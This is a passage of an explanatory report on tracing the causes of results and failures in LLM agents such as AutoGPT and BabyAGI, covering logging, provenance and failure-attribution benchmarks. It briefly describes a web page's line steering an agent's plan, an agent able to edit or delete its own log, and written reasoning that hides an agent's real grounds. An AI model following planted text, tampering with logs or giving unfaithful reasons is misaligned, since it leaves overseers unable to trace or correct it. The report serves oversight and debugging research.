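Llama usually wandered and usually got there anyway. Claude was much steadier, but when it was wrong it tended to be wrong in the same way each time. (Some of the "wrong" answers were right. The scoring program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the official answer was "Pasek & Paul".)

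Varied paths are still a warning sign. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with few paths and 41–65% on tasks with many, though hard questions partly explain both the varied paths and the errors. Mehta found a practical use for this, which is to run an agent three times and accept the answer only if all three runs agree. For three of the four models, that raised accuracy to 87–88% on the 54–62% of questions where the runs agreed. It costs three times as much and doesn't catch an agent that makes the same mistake every time. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that rewarding consistent behaviour during training makes agents vary less, but this can also leave an agent repeating the same mistake.

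An unpredictable path is mostly a nuisance when a program answers questions from a fixed set of passages, but it is more serious when the steps themselves have effects. Two AutoGPT runs could produce the same market report while one wrote three files and the other wrote thirty and spent four times as much on GPT-4. A user who read only the reports would think the program was predictable.

### What stronger models have changed

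Stronger models make far fewer errors per step. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that had to answer immediately managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, these counts would mean a success rate per step of about 99.8% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. Each count comes from a single long reply, so the results don't show that an agent could get through 2,176 rounds of prompts, commands and web pages.

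Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little. They assessed reliability by whether agents behaved consistently, coped with changes to their instructions or tools, and realistically estimated their own chances of success. A person would hardly notice the changes, such as a different date format or "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

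Newer models are not always more consistent. When Mehta had four models repair software, the number of steps varied between repeated runs by about 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 3 Pro varied more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, although it came out after both. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 may well vary less, but people also give them much longer tasks. An agent that got each step right 99.99% of the time but never repaired a mistake would still fail in about 63% of runs of 10,000 steps.

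## Why is it hard to trace a result back to its cause?

Tracing an agent's result is hard because most records list what the agent did but not what it based each step on. The *trace* is the full sequence of prompts, outputs, commands and results from a run, and the *log* is the part of the trace that the program saves. Suppose AutoGPT writes a market report with a wrong price. The log might show that the agent ran two searches, opened four web pages and wrote a file.

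*Provenance* is the record of which earlier texts and events went into an output. The wrong price may have come from one of the four pages, from a summary the model wrote earlier, or from GPT-4's training data. A *cause* is any factor that would have changed the result if it had been different. If a badly chosen search term led the agent to an outdated page, the price came from that page, and the search term is one of the causes.

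Even a complete log records only what happened in one run. To find the cause of a result, you have to compare that run with others in which something was different. Suppose two of the pages gave the same wrong price, $40, and both were in the prompt when the model wrote "$40". The log would contain the full text of both pages, but it wouldn't show which one the model used. If you repeated the run with one page removed at a time, the remaining page would still supply the price, and you would wrongly conclude that neither page was a cause.

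*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agent runs, sorts the links in a provenance record by how they were made. A link is *instrumented* if the running program recorded it, and *declared* if the agent reported it. It is *inferred* if a person or model judged afterwards that one item led to another, and *derived* if software computed it from existing links. BabyAGI and AutoGPT recorded very few links between their steps, so anyone studying an old run has to infer most of them.

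### Instructions of uncertain origin

Chat models receive a prompt as a series of labeled messages. "System" normally marks the developer's instructions, "user" marks what a person typed, and "assistant" marks the model's own replies. Both versions of AutoGPT used these labels loosely. Auto-GPT's scaffold put retrieved memories in a system message, although they contained the model's old replies and the results of its commands. LangChain's version also stored each command's result as a system message. Text from a stranger's website could therefore end up under the label meant for the developer's instructions. LangChain's version also labeled its own fixed sentence, "Determine which next command to use", as a user message.

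Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three laptops, and a review page includes the line "Readers should also see our warranty guide." The model adds "check warranties" to its plan. Several cycles later, the review is no longer in the prompt, but the memory search returns the old plan, and the model starts searching for warranty guides. The last prompt contains the user's goal and the model's plan, so the model seems to have come up with the search itself. Only the earlier prompts would show that the search began with a line on the review page.

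It doesn't help much to treat everything in a prompt as a possible source. Each AutoGPT prompt normally included recent replies, which the model had written from earlier prompts, so nearly every step could have influenced the final result. If each reply can draw on all the replies before it, the number of possible routes from the first reply to the *n*th is

2ⁿ⁻²

because each of the *n* − 2 replies in between may or may not be on the route. A run of 10 steps has 256 possible routes, and a run of 30 has about 268 million. AutoGPT's small prompt ruled many of them out, but to know which ones, you would need a record of what fitted into each prompt.

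### Where BabyAGI's tasks came from

BabyAGI should be easier to trace, because each task has a name and the program carries out one at a time. In every cycle, the scaffold sends one result to the model and receives new tasks in return, so it could save that result's number with each new task. LangChain's code doesn't save that link, and the ranking call can even change the new task's number.

In LangChain's weather run, this became a problem right after the first result, a to-do list of four steps, none of which mentioned rain. The next printed task list had five tasks, including one to collect data on expected precipitation. Between the two lists, the scaffold made one model call to create tasks and another to rank them, but printed neither reply. The creation call probably added the precipitation task, since that was its job, but the ranking call could also have done so. The word "temperature"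 had also disappeared from the step "Analyze the temperature data and create a weather report", and either call could have removed it.

Better bookkeeping would solve most of this. The scaffold could give every task a permanent number and have the ranking call return only those numbers in a new order, so that it couldn't reword, add or merge tasks. For each new task, the scaffold could also store the number of the result that was in the prompt when the model proposed it. But this record wouldn't show whether the model used that result to come up with the task. After the invented forecast of 55–68°F, the model proposed comparing the expected range with the historical average, which plausibly built on the forecast. It also proposed looking for weather warnings, which it could have thought of from the objective alone. The scaffold would link both tasks to the forecast in the same way.

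### Prompts that nobody saved

According to its logging code, AutoGPT saved the "thoughts" section of each reply, with the time, in a file called "activity.log". It added every new run to the end of the same file, and the lines had no run number. The entries show the model's output but not the prompt that produced it, which depended on a memory search and on how much recent history fit.

Suppose the agent repeats a search it ran ten steps earlier. The first search may have dropped out of the prompt, in which case a longer history or better memory search might help. Or the model may have ignored it even though it was still in the prompt, in which case more history would only cost more money. The thoughts and commands could be identical in both cases, so a programmer couldn't tell from the activity log alone which problem to fix.

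The program could save the assembled prompt, except for the fixed instructions, which a programmer could reconstruct from the settings. But it did so only in debug logs, which users had to turn on with an extra command. Auto-GPT's *Usage* suggests turning them on if users "notice weird behavior" in their agent. A user who waited until then would have no saved prompts from the strange run, and the next run might be normal.

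### Calls inside calls

AutoGPT's helper agents made its record less complete. The main agent received only a helper's reply, and deleting the helper deleted its message history. The code that managed the helpers kept these histories in the computer's memory and had no function for saving them, so they also disappeared when the program closed.

This loss was limited. Everything the helpers received came from the main agent, so a full record of the main agent's commands would contain most of each conversation. But a helper's reply could still mix facts from the text it had been given with facts GPT-3.5 had learned in training, with no indication of which were which.

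A single tool command can hide many model calls. LangChain's command for asking a question about a web page splits the page into pieces of up to 500 characters, with a small overlap, and sends them to the model four at a time with the question. It then sends the partial answers back to the model to be combined into one. A page of 48,000 characters becomes roughly 100 pieces, which takes 25 calls plus the final one. The main agent receives only the final answer. If one of the 25 calls got a table wrong, the main agent's log would contain the resulting wrong answer but not the mistake that caused it.

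### Tracing a marathon time

LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* prints a complete run of its AutoGPT version with GPT-4 and a sampling temperature of 1. The goal was to find the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years ending in 2022 and make a table of years, names, countries and times. The model issued nine commands:

1. Search the web for the times.
2. Search again in slightly different words.
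3. Ask a question about Wikipedia's list of Boston Marathon winners.
4. Write the results to a file.
5. Write the same results to a second file.
6. Write a third file, with a new row for 2020.
7. Display the third file as a table.
8. Display it again.
9. Finish.

The final message was that the table existed and the task was complete. It didn't include the table, so the last results anyone could read are those displayed by command 8. They include a time of 2:06:51 for Evans Chebet, the 2022 winner. To find out where that time came from, we can work backwards:

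| Step | What the log contains | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Command 8 | The name of the third file and the table, including 2:06:51 | The file was the source |
| Command 6 | The full text that GPT-4 wrote to the third file | GPT-4's reply was the source |
| Commands 4 and 5 | The same time in two earlier files | GPT-4 may have copied it from its earlier replies |
| Command 3 | Wikipedia's address and the question, but no answer | The evidence ends here |
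| Commands 1 and 2 | The search terms, but no results | The evidence ends here too |

The log is incomplete because LangChain's code prints each of the model's replies but adds the results of the model's commands to the history and the memory store without printing them. The published notebook contains a line that would have printed each assembled prompt, but it is commented out.

We can still make a good guess about where some of the times came from. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021 and Chebet won in April 2022, so his time probably came from the web. Benson Kipruto's probably did too, because the 2021 race took place in October. But GPT-4 could easily have learned the 2018 and 2019 times in training. The table may therefore mix facts from the web with facts from training, with no sign of this in the log.

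Wikipedia is the most likely web source. After the first search, GPT-4 wrote that the results did not include the specific information it needed, and after the Wikipedia question it wrote that it had found the times. These are declared links, though, and the model's statements in this run were not always reliable. Before command 2, it wrote that it had to stop searching and query a web page, then issued another search. The Wikipedia page may also never have loaded. If a page fails to load, LangChain's code passes on the error message as if it were the page's text, and the printed log would look the same.

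The 2020 row, "Canceled due to COVID-19 pandemic", is harder to explain. It first appears in the third file, but the agent ran no searches and opened no pages between the second file and the third. The information could have come from an earlier web result or from GPT-4's training, and a retrieved memory might have prompted the change. Or the model may simply have sampled a different answer the third time it wrote the table.

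All four times are correct, but that doesn't show where they came from. They are all from the men's open race, although the user asked for the winning times without specifying men or women. The log contains no decision to leave out the women. GPT-4 might have interpreted the question as being about men, or the answer about the Wikipedia page might have included only men.

The log contains far more detail about displaying the table's five rows than about where they came from, because LangChain had set the display tool to print its own steps. Those steps include text about how many rows to show, followed by a conclusion that it had used the wrong tool.

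### Why nobody can replay the original runs

A programmer investigating a fault in ordinary software tries to reproduce it. Controlling the random sampling and the clock wouldn't have been enough to reproduce a fault in these agents, because websites and models also change.

Mialon and colleagues had this problem during their tests on GAIA. One question was about the colour of the object that hides James Bond and his companion at the end of *Goldfinger*. ChatGPT's browsing tool first searched for the colour of the "object", learned more about the scene, and then searched for a parachute instead. It correctly answered orange and white. OpenAI later removed that version of the browsing tool, and the researchers could not reproduce the run with the new one.

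They also warned that companies can change the model behind an interface, and that a Wikipedia edit can remove the evidence needed to answer a question. For facts likely to change, they advised question writers to specify a version of the page. Their paper follows good practice by giving the exact version of AutoGPT's code they tested, but the model and the web pages it used could still change.

GPT-4's withdrawal in October 2026 was also not the whole story. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it covered the general name "gpt-4" and the version of June 2023 it then referred to. The original March 2023 version, which early AutoGPT users would have had, shut down seven months earlier, on 26 March 2026. Anyone who reran an old script in summer 2026 would have got a later model under the same name. A log that contains only "gpt-4", like LangChain's notebook, doesn't identify the model precisely.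 (OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model, so exact reruns may not be impossible for everyone.)

A programmer can also replay a run without calling a model, by feeding the saved replies and command results back to the scaffold and checking how it handles them. This would be enough to find a bug in BabyAGI's parser, for instance. But if the programmer changes something that alters a prompt, the saved replies no longer apply, and the programmer has to call the model again to find out what would have happened.

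And one new run isn't enough when runs vary anyway. Suppose a report contains a certain error in 60% of runs when a web page is in the prompt and in 40% when it isn't. With *n* runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n* + 0.4 × 0.6 / *n*)

With 20 runs of each kind, the noise is about 15 percentage points, so a real difference of 20 points could easily be missed. With 100 of each, the noise falls to about 7 points, but at 2023 prices those 200 AutoGPT runs of 50 steps would cost about $1,500 to test one suspicious web page.

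### Does readable text solve the problem?

Language model agents are arguably unusually easy to trace. The calculations inside a language model involve billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. But between calls to the model, an agent works through text, such as plans, commands and search results, which an investigator can read without special knowledge of neural networks.

Model interfaces keep nothing between requests, as Slack's *managing context in long run agentic applications* points out, so the scaffold must have the entire prompt when it makes each call and can save a copy. AutoGPT's prompts were missing because of a choice about what to log, not because self-prompting made the loss unavoidable.

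Text is also easy to change. An investigator can delete a paragraph from a saved prompt, run the call several times and compare the replies. Some of the best evidence about how self-prompting loops go wrong comes from editing histories in this way, as in the running-sum and investment-fund experiments.

If LangChain had saved every prompt and result from the marathon run, an investigator could search them for "2:06:51" and find out within seconds whether Wikipedia's answer contained it. Distinctive numbers and names suit this kind of search. The decision to report only men would be harder to trace, because it may not correspond to any sentence in the text. The investigator could add "men and women" to the question and run it again, but even a changed answer wouldn't explain why GPT-4 had interpreted the original wording as it did. Reading the text wouldn't be enough to explain it either,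 because the choice happened inside a single model call.

The amount of text also makes tracing hard. Fifty AutoGPT prompts of 3,000 tokens each come to about 112,000 words, the length of a long novel, though much of it is repeated. Mialon and colleagues found AutoGPT's output so long and "less interpretable" that they moved their examples of it to the supplementary material. They also didn't grade how any system reached its answers, because different paths could lead to the right one and they saw no simple way to score them.

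Readable text makes good tracing possible and is an advantage over having to study the inside of a network. It mostly helps establish provenance, and it helps identify causes only if the investigator can still run the model.

### What a sufficient record contains

Most of what an investigator needs is easy to save during a run and very hard to recover later:

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
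|---|---|
| Permanent numbers for the run, each step and each task | To follow a task after it moves or changes its wording |
| The full prompt for every model call, including those made by tools and helpers | To know what text the model received |
| The exact versions of the model and scaffold, and their settings | To repeat a call while the model is still available |
| The raw reply and any repaired version | To separate the model's mistakes from the scaffold's |
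| Every command and its full result, with dated copies of web pages | To check a fact after its source has changed |
| Each memory search, what it returned and what the scaffold left out | To tell missing information from ignored information |
| The result that was in the prompt when the model proposed a task | To trace the task back to an earlier step |
| Files and memories at the start, and every human approval or edit | To recognise material that came from people or earlier runs |

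At about four characters per token, the fifty prompts above take up around 600 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo, so storage is a poor reason to leave anything out of the record. Privacy is a better reason, since complete prompts can include private emails, customer records and passwords. A company may be right to delete or mask some of this, but doing so makes it harder to trace what the agent did with it.

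An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats protection against modification as a separate property of a trace. AutoGPT's log was an ordinary text file on the same computer as the agent. If the user had enabled shell commands, the model could in principle have used one to edit or delete the log, perhaps while clearing up unneeded files. Sending a copy to another computer during the run would reduce this risk.

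### Tracing tools and the EU's logging duty

Developers no longer have to build all of this themselves. LangChain later introduced LangSmith, a commercial service that records each model call and tool call in a run. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording the same kinds of events from generative AI, so different tools can read the records.

Both store a run as nested steps. OpenTelemetry calls each step a *span*, with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the step that contains it. The Wikipedia question from the marathon run would look something like this:

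- Agent run
  - Model call that chooses the next command
  - Web page tool
    - Load the Wikipedia page
    - Model calls, one for each group of page pieces
    - Model call that combines the partial answers

This would have filled the worst gap in LangChain's printed log if the spans included the text. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording prompts and replies optional, partly because they can be large or sensitive. Without the text, the trace would still contain each call's order, duration and token count. That's useful for finding a slow or expensive step, but it wouldn't show whether Wikipedia's answer included 2:06:51.

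Nesting also shows which step called which, but not which output went into which. The Wikipedia question and the third file would both sit directly under the agent run, with no link between them, even if all the times in the file came from Wikipedia. A developer can add such links separately using PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. *From Agent Traces to Trust* also lists PROV-AGENT, a 2025 version for AI agents. The scaffold can reliably record that a result was in a prompt, but a developer still has to infer or test whether the model used it. LangSmith makes testing easier by letting a developer open a recorded model call, edit the prompt and run it again.

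The law requires less than this. The EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and let companies monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. This duty would not cover an agent that only looks up marathon times, but it would probably cover a similar agent that ranked job applicants.

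The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them. The new dates would be as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so companies need to check which date applies. For most high-risk systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but doesn't list what they must contain. It is therefore unclear whether a company whose agent rejected an applicant would have to keep the assembled prompt or only a record of the rejection.

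## How accurately can people and software find the step that went wrong?

*Failure attribution* means identifying the step, and the agent, responsible for a failed run. To test how well software does this, researchers have people label the faulty step in a set of failed runs, then score the software on whether it finds the same one. In the first large test, in 2025, the best methods named the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven. The best models of 2026 find the right step in about half of short runs and 40% of long ones. Experts also disagree, partly because "the step that went wrong" has several reasonable definitions.

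### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset behind most later work. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which language model agents take turns on a shared task. The tasks are questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a similar set of web research questions. A program called CaptainAgent assembled most of the teams automatically, and their 126 runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs, some up to 130 steps long, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with a web browsing agent and an agent that coordinates the others.

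To define the faulty step, Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting a mistake at step *t*. Everything before it stays the same, and the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the mistake is a *decisive error* when

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(corrected run) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened in the corrected versions, which were never run. Their guidelines also differed from the formal definition. They first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then looked for that agent's earliest mistake. They had to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

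The work took the experts 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. The published dataset therefore has one firm answer for every run, including those they were unsure about at first.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways:

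- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The table averages results from two versions of the test, one that gave the model the correct answer to the original question and one that didn't.

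| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Binary search | 37% | 20% | 44% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

In the paper, reading everything at once was the best method for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2% accuracy.

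Naming the agent that caused the failure is easier than finding the exact step, partly because a run has only a few agents but may have a hundred steps. Knowing how the run ended also helps identify the agent, but a model reading step by step has to answer before it reaches the end. Finding the exact step means picking out one passage in a long text, which GPT-4o did badly when given the whole log at once. On long runs, though, its answer using this method was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time.

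Binary search fails if the model makes one wrong choice, because it can't return to a half it has ruled out. A log of 128 steps takes seven halvings. If each choice had an 80% chance of being right, the search would find the right step in about 21% of runs (0.8⁷).

Combining methods helped a little. When GPT-4o named the agent at fault from the full log and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12% of long runs, but this used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web browsing agent as Magentic-One's most frequent source of failure, so a developer would know what to fix first.

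### What the log needs to contain

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing prompts make it impossible to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete prompts, tool results and descriptions of each system, plus working copies of the systems for re-running them.

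They also define the failure step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t*\* = min {*t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails}

If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, the failure step is the missed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. Three experts labelled the runs independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent failed and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

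Chen and colleagues removed information to test how much its absence matters. GPT-4o could look up individual steps as needed and had the correct answer or, for programming tasks, the test results.

| What GPT-4o could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No prompts | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

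The paper's headline improvement of "up to 76%" is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. This is good evidence for saving full prompts. But even with all the information, GPT-4o named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten, so better logging solved only part of the problem.

Re-running the systems raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%. The software proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the prompt at each one to prevent the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. Chen and colleagues didn't continue to the end because many runs would have failed even after a good correction, so the method tests whether an agent's behaviour improves over those three steps, not whether the task succeeds.

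Early mistakes were especially hard to find. A bad plan can look sensible until the agents try to carry it out. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy in identifying the failure step was 8% when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third.

### Using the model's internal signals

Three papers from October 2026 describe methods that use a model's internal calculations rather than its written answer. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which researchers can read if the model's weights are public. All three methods use hidden states to score each step, then pick the step with the highest score as the one that went wrong.

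Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the best prompting method found the right step in 14% of Who&When's short runs and 7% of its long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. That name seems too strong, because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model wasn't. The hidden states clearly contain useful information, but much of the information about which patterns indicate a mistake may have come from the probe's training.

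They also tried *grafting*, which strengthens the connection between parts of the model that focus on the faulty step and parts that produce the answer. It beat prompting in all seven small models they tested but usually did worse than the probe. Finding the parts to connect also required labelled runs.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, a method meant to avoid most of the labelling of faulty steps. It starts with failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Even in a failed run, most steps are ordinary, so SOAP finds common patterns in the hidden states and gives high scores to steps that fit a selected group of those patterns poorly.

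The most suspicious step often comes after the real mistake. One wrong click can lead to an irrelevant page and then a long series of failed recovery attempts. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they relied on:

new score of step *i* = *S*ᵢ + *γB*ᵢ

Here *S*ᵢ is the step's original score and *B*ᵢ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how strongly the model drew on step *i* when processing them. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on short runs but only from 33% to 34% on long ones. SOAP still relies on some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose *γ* and several other settings. They had only about a dozen labelled runs for the long-run settings.

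Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, used labels to train a separate network on 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. The network processes each run in full, in both directions, and learns to represent the faulty step differently from the others. The table compares the October methods with prompting on Who&When.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
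| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20% | 8% |
| Best score from prompting a recent model | 52% | 39% |
| Probe on Qwen 7B | 48% | 29% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

The recent models are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for short runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for long ones, both from Zheng and colleagues' tests. Judging from the reported percentages, those tests covered only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the 39% for long runs represents 11 runs and has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The labels have been public since 2025, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Even so, prompting a much stronger model now seems to work about as well as the specialised methods, which run on smaller models and are cheaper.

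On TraceElephant, ReCast found the faulty step in 36% of CaptainAgent's runs and 27% of Magentic-One's. It reached 91% on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on part of it. The runs in Who&When Pro failed because researchers inserted an error at a known step. Inserted errors appear to be easier to find. GPT-5.6 Luna, without special training, found 64% of them but only 32% of the faulty steps in Who&When's short runs. ReCast's 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find mistakes that agents make on their own.

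A short list of suspect steps may be enough for a developer. In CaptainAgent's TraceElephant runs, which average about 20 steps, ReCast's top five candidates included the step that went wrong 78% of the time.

### When two errors each cause the failure

Suppose a user asks for the total price of a laptop and a printer, which cost $800 and $150. At step 3 an agent misreads the laptop's price as $900, and at step 6 it misreads the printer's as $200. A checking agent approves both prices at step 7, and the system reports the total at step 8.

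| Laptop price at step 3 | Printer price at step 6 | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | $1,100 | Failure |
| Correct | Wrong | $1,000 | Failure |
| Wrong | Correct | $1,050 | Failure |
| Correct | Correct | $950 | Success |

Either error alone would make the total wrong, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. If you correct one price and leave the other steps unchanged, the run still fails, so neither error is decisive by that test.

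The published definitions get around this in different ways:

| Definition | Step responsible |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: correct a mistake and make the later actions correct too | 3 |
| Jin and colleagues: correct an action and re-run the system from there | 3 if the re-run gets the printer's price right, otherwise probably none |
| *HPFA* (2026): the earliest step whose replacement can lead to success when the model redoes everything after it | 3, or possibly an earlier step |
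| Chen and colleagues: the earliest step after which failure is inevitable | 7, where the checker misses both errors |
| *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026): the earliest incorrect action that contributed | 3 |
| *SIRCA* (2026): a set of root causes | Possibly both 3 and 6 |

Some of these definitions give odd results when taken literally. If all later actions become correct, fixing a harmless typo at step 1 also turns the run into a success, so Zhang and colleagues' formula would count the typo as decisive. *HPFA*'s definition has a similar problem, because redoing everything after step 1 gives the model another chance to get both prices right.

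Which step gets blamed can depend on chance, because re-running the agent doesn't always give the same result. If the agent misreads the printer's price 70% of the time and the checker never notices, correcting step 3 leads to success in only 30% of re-runs. One researcher might therefore label step 3 as decisive while another finds no decisive step in the same log.

Without a checker, the failure step under Chen and colleagues' definition would be step 8, because the agent could look up both prices again at any time before answering. But they found that most failure steps in Magentic-One's runs came early, so their experts probably judged whether the system was likely to recover, not whether it could.

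A developer benefits most from knowing about both errors, since fixing only step 3 would lead to another wrong total. Benchmarks such as Who&When accept only one root cause, so *SIRCA* needs an extra stage to choose one from those it finds.

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered at fault in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper's benchmark keeps all the answers and ranks steps by how many experts chose them.

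In and colleagues sampled several answers from each model and found that the answers matched the experts' views well. They blame earlier low scores on the benchmarks rather than the models' abilities. Their criticism of the benchmarks is fair, but a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass. Newer models also score much higher than GPT-4o on Who&When's single-answer labels, which suggests that GPT-4o's ability also limited its score.

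### Naming the kind of failure

Other researchers classify failures without looking for one responsible step. The best-known scheme for multi-agent systems is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which has 14 types of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review, reports that MAST's dataset covers more than 1,600 runs and that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual model errors. The review also describes a study of 120 single-agent runs in which agents reasoned incoherently, ignored tool results, and repeated the same action, as BabyAGI did when it restarted its list of tutorials.

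A failure's category helps a developer choose a type of fix, but it doesn't establish the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports the MAST researchers' finding that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". A missing check in a failed run may therefore not have contributed to the failure.

TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, requires a list of all the errors in a run. *DCFA* (2026) focuses on the decisive error because it is the most practical place to make a repair. That makes sense when a run has one main fault. In the shopping example, TRAIL's approach would be more useful, though a full list can include mistakes that made no difference.

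### Testing a correction by running it

A log alone can't establish a cause, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to test suspected causes directly. To show that an earlier error caused a later action, a researcher would restore the system to that point, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. If the error also changed a file, the researcher would have to restore the system to a point before the change or repair the file as well.

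Restoring the system exactly is difficult because a saved state can leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of actions to remove the model's own randomness. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

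A researcher who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the problem. Checking for success or failure would also have missed it, because the final outcome never changed in this experiment.

### What this means for AutoGPT and BabyAGI

None of these studies tested AutoGPT or BabyAGI. In AutoGPT, identifying the agent at fault would usually be trivial because one main model chose every command. In BabyAGI, an investigator could try to identify which prompt (execution, creation or ranking) produced the faulty reply. Chen and colleagues' definition of an agent allows this because it includes parts of a single-agent program.

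Their closest match to AutoGPT is SWE-agent, a single-agent program that edits code. GPT-4o correctly identified the step that went wrong in 30% of SWE-agent's 44 failed runs, or 34% with re-running. It had the full prompts and software test results. GPT-4o would probably have done worse on AutoGPT runs, because AutoGPT's normal log lacked the prompts and a goal such as "increase net worth" has no correct answer to check against. Many BabyAGI runs had no clear outcome because they continued until the user stopped them.

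The definitions also fit these programs badly when the fault is in the scaffold. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as possible causes. If BabyAGI's parser silently dropped a sensible task, their method would still have to attribute the failure to one of the model's replies.

LangChain's first weather run has a similar problem. BabyAGI had no access to weather data, so it could not have produced a real forecast whatever it did next. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, failure was already inevitable at the first step, even though the model wrote a reasonable to-do list there. Whoever set up the run without giving BabyAGI weather data made the actual mistake.

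## Do an agent's written thoughts show why it acted?

An agent's written thoughts often influence its next action, but they can leave out other things that influenced it. AutoGPT printed a thought, some reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism before each command, so users seemed to be reading the program's reasons as it worked. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output. Reasoning can be sensible but unfaithful. For example, AutoGPT might write that it picked a supplier for its low prices when it would have picked that supplier at any price because a web page recommended it.

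### What AutoGPT's format made possible

The reply format in *AutoGPT's Prompt* puts the thoughts before the command, so the thoughts could influence which command the model chose. They could also influence later commands when later prompts included old replies. If the command had come first, the thoughts could have influenced only later commands.

The order within the thoughts was less helpful. The thought itself came first and the reasoning second. In the run that searched for GPT-4 news, the first field already contained the decision to save the results to a file, so the model was giving reasons for a choice it had just written down. The self-criticism came after the plan, so it couldn't change the plan in that reply, though it could still change the command.

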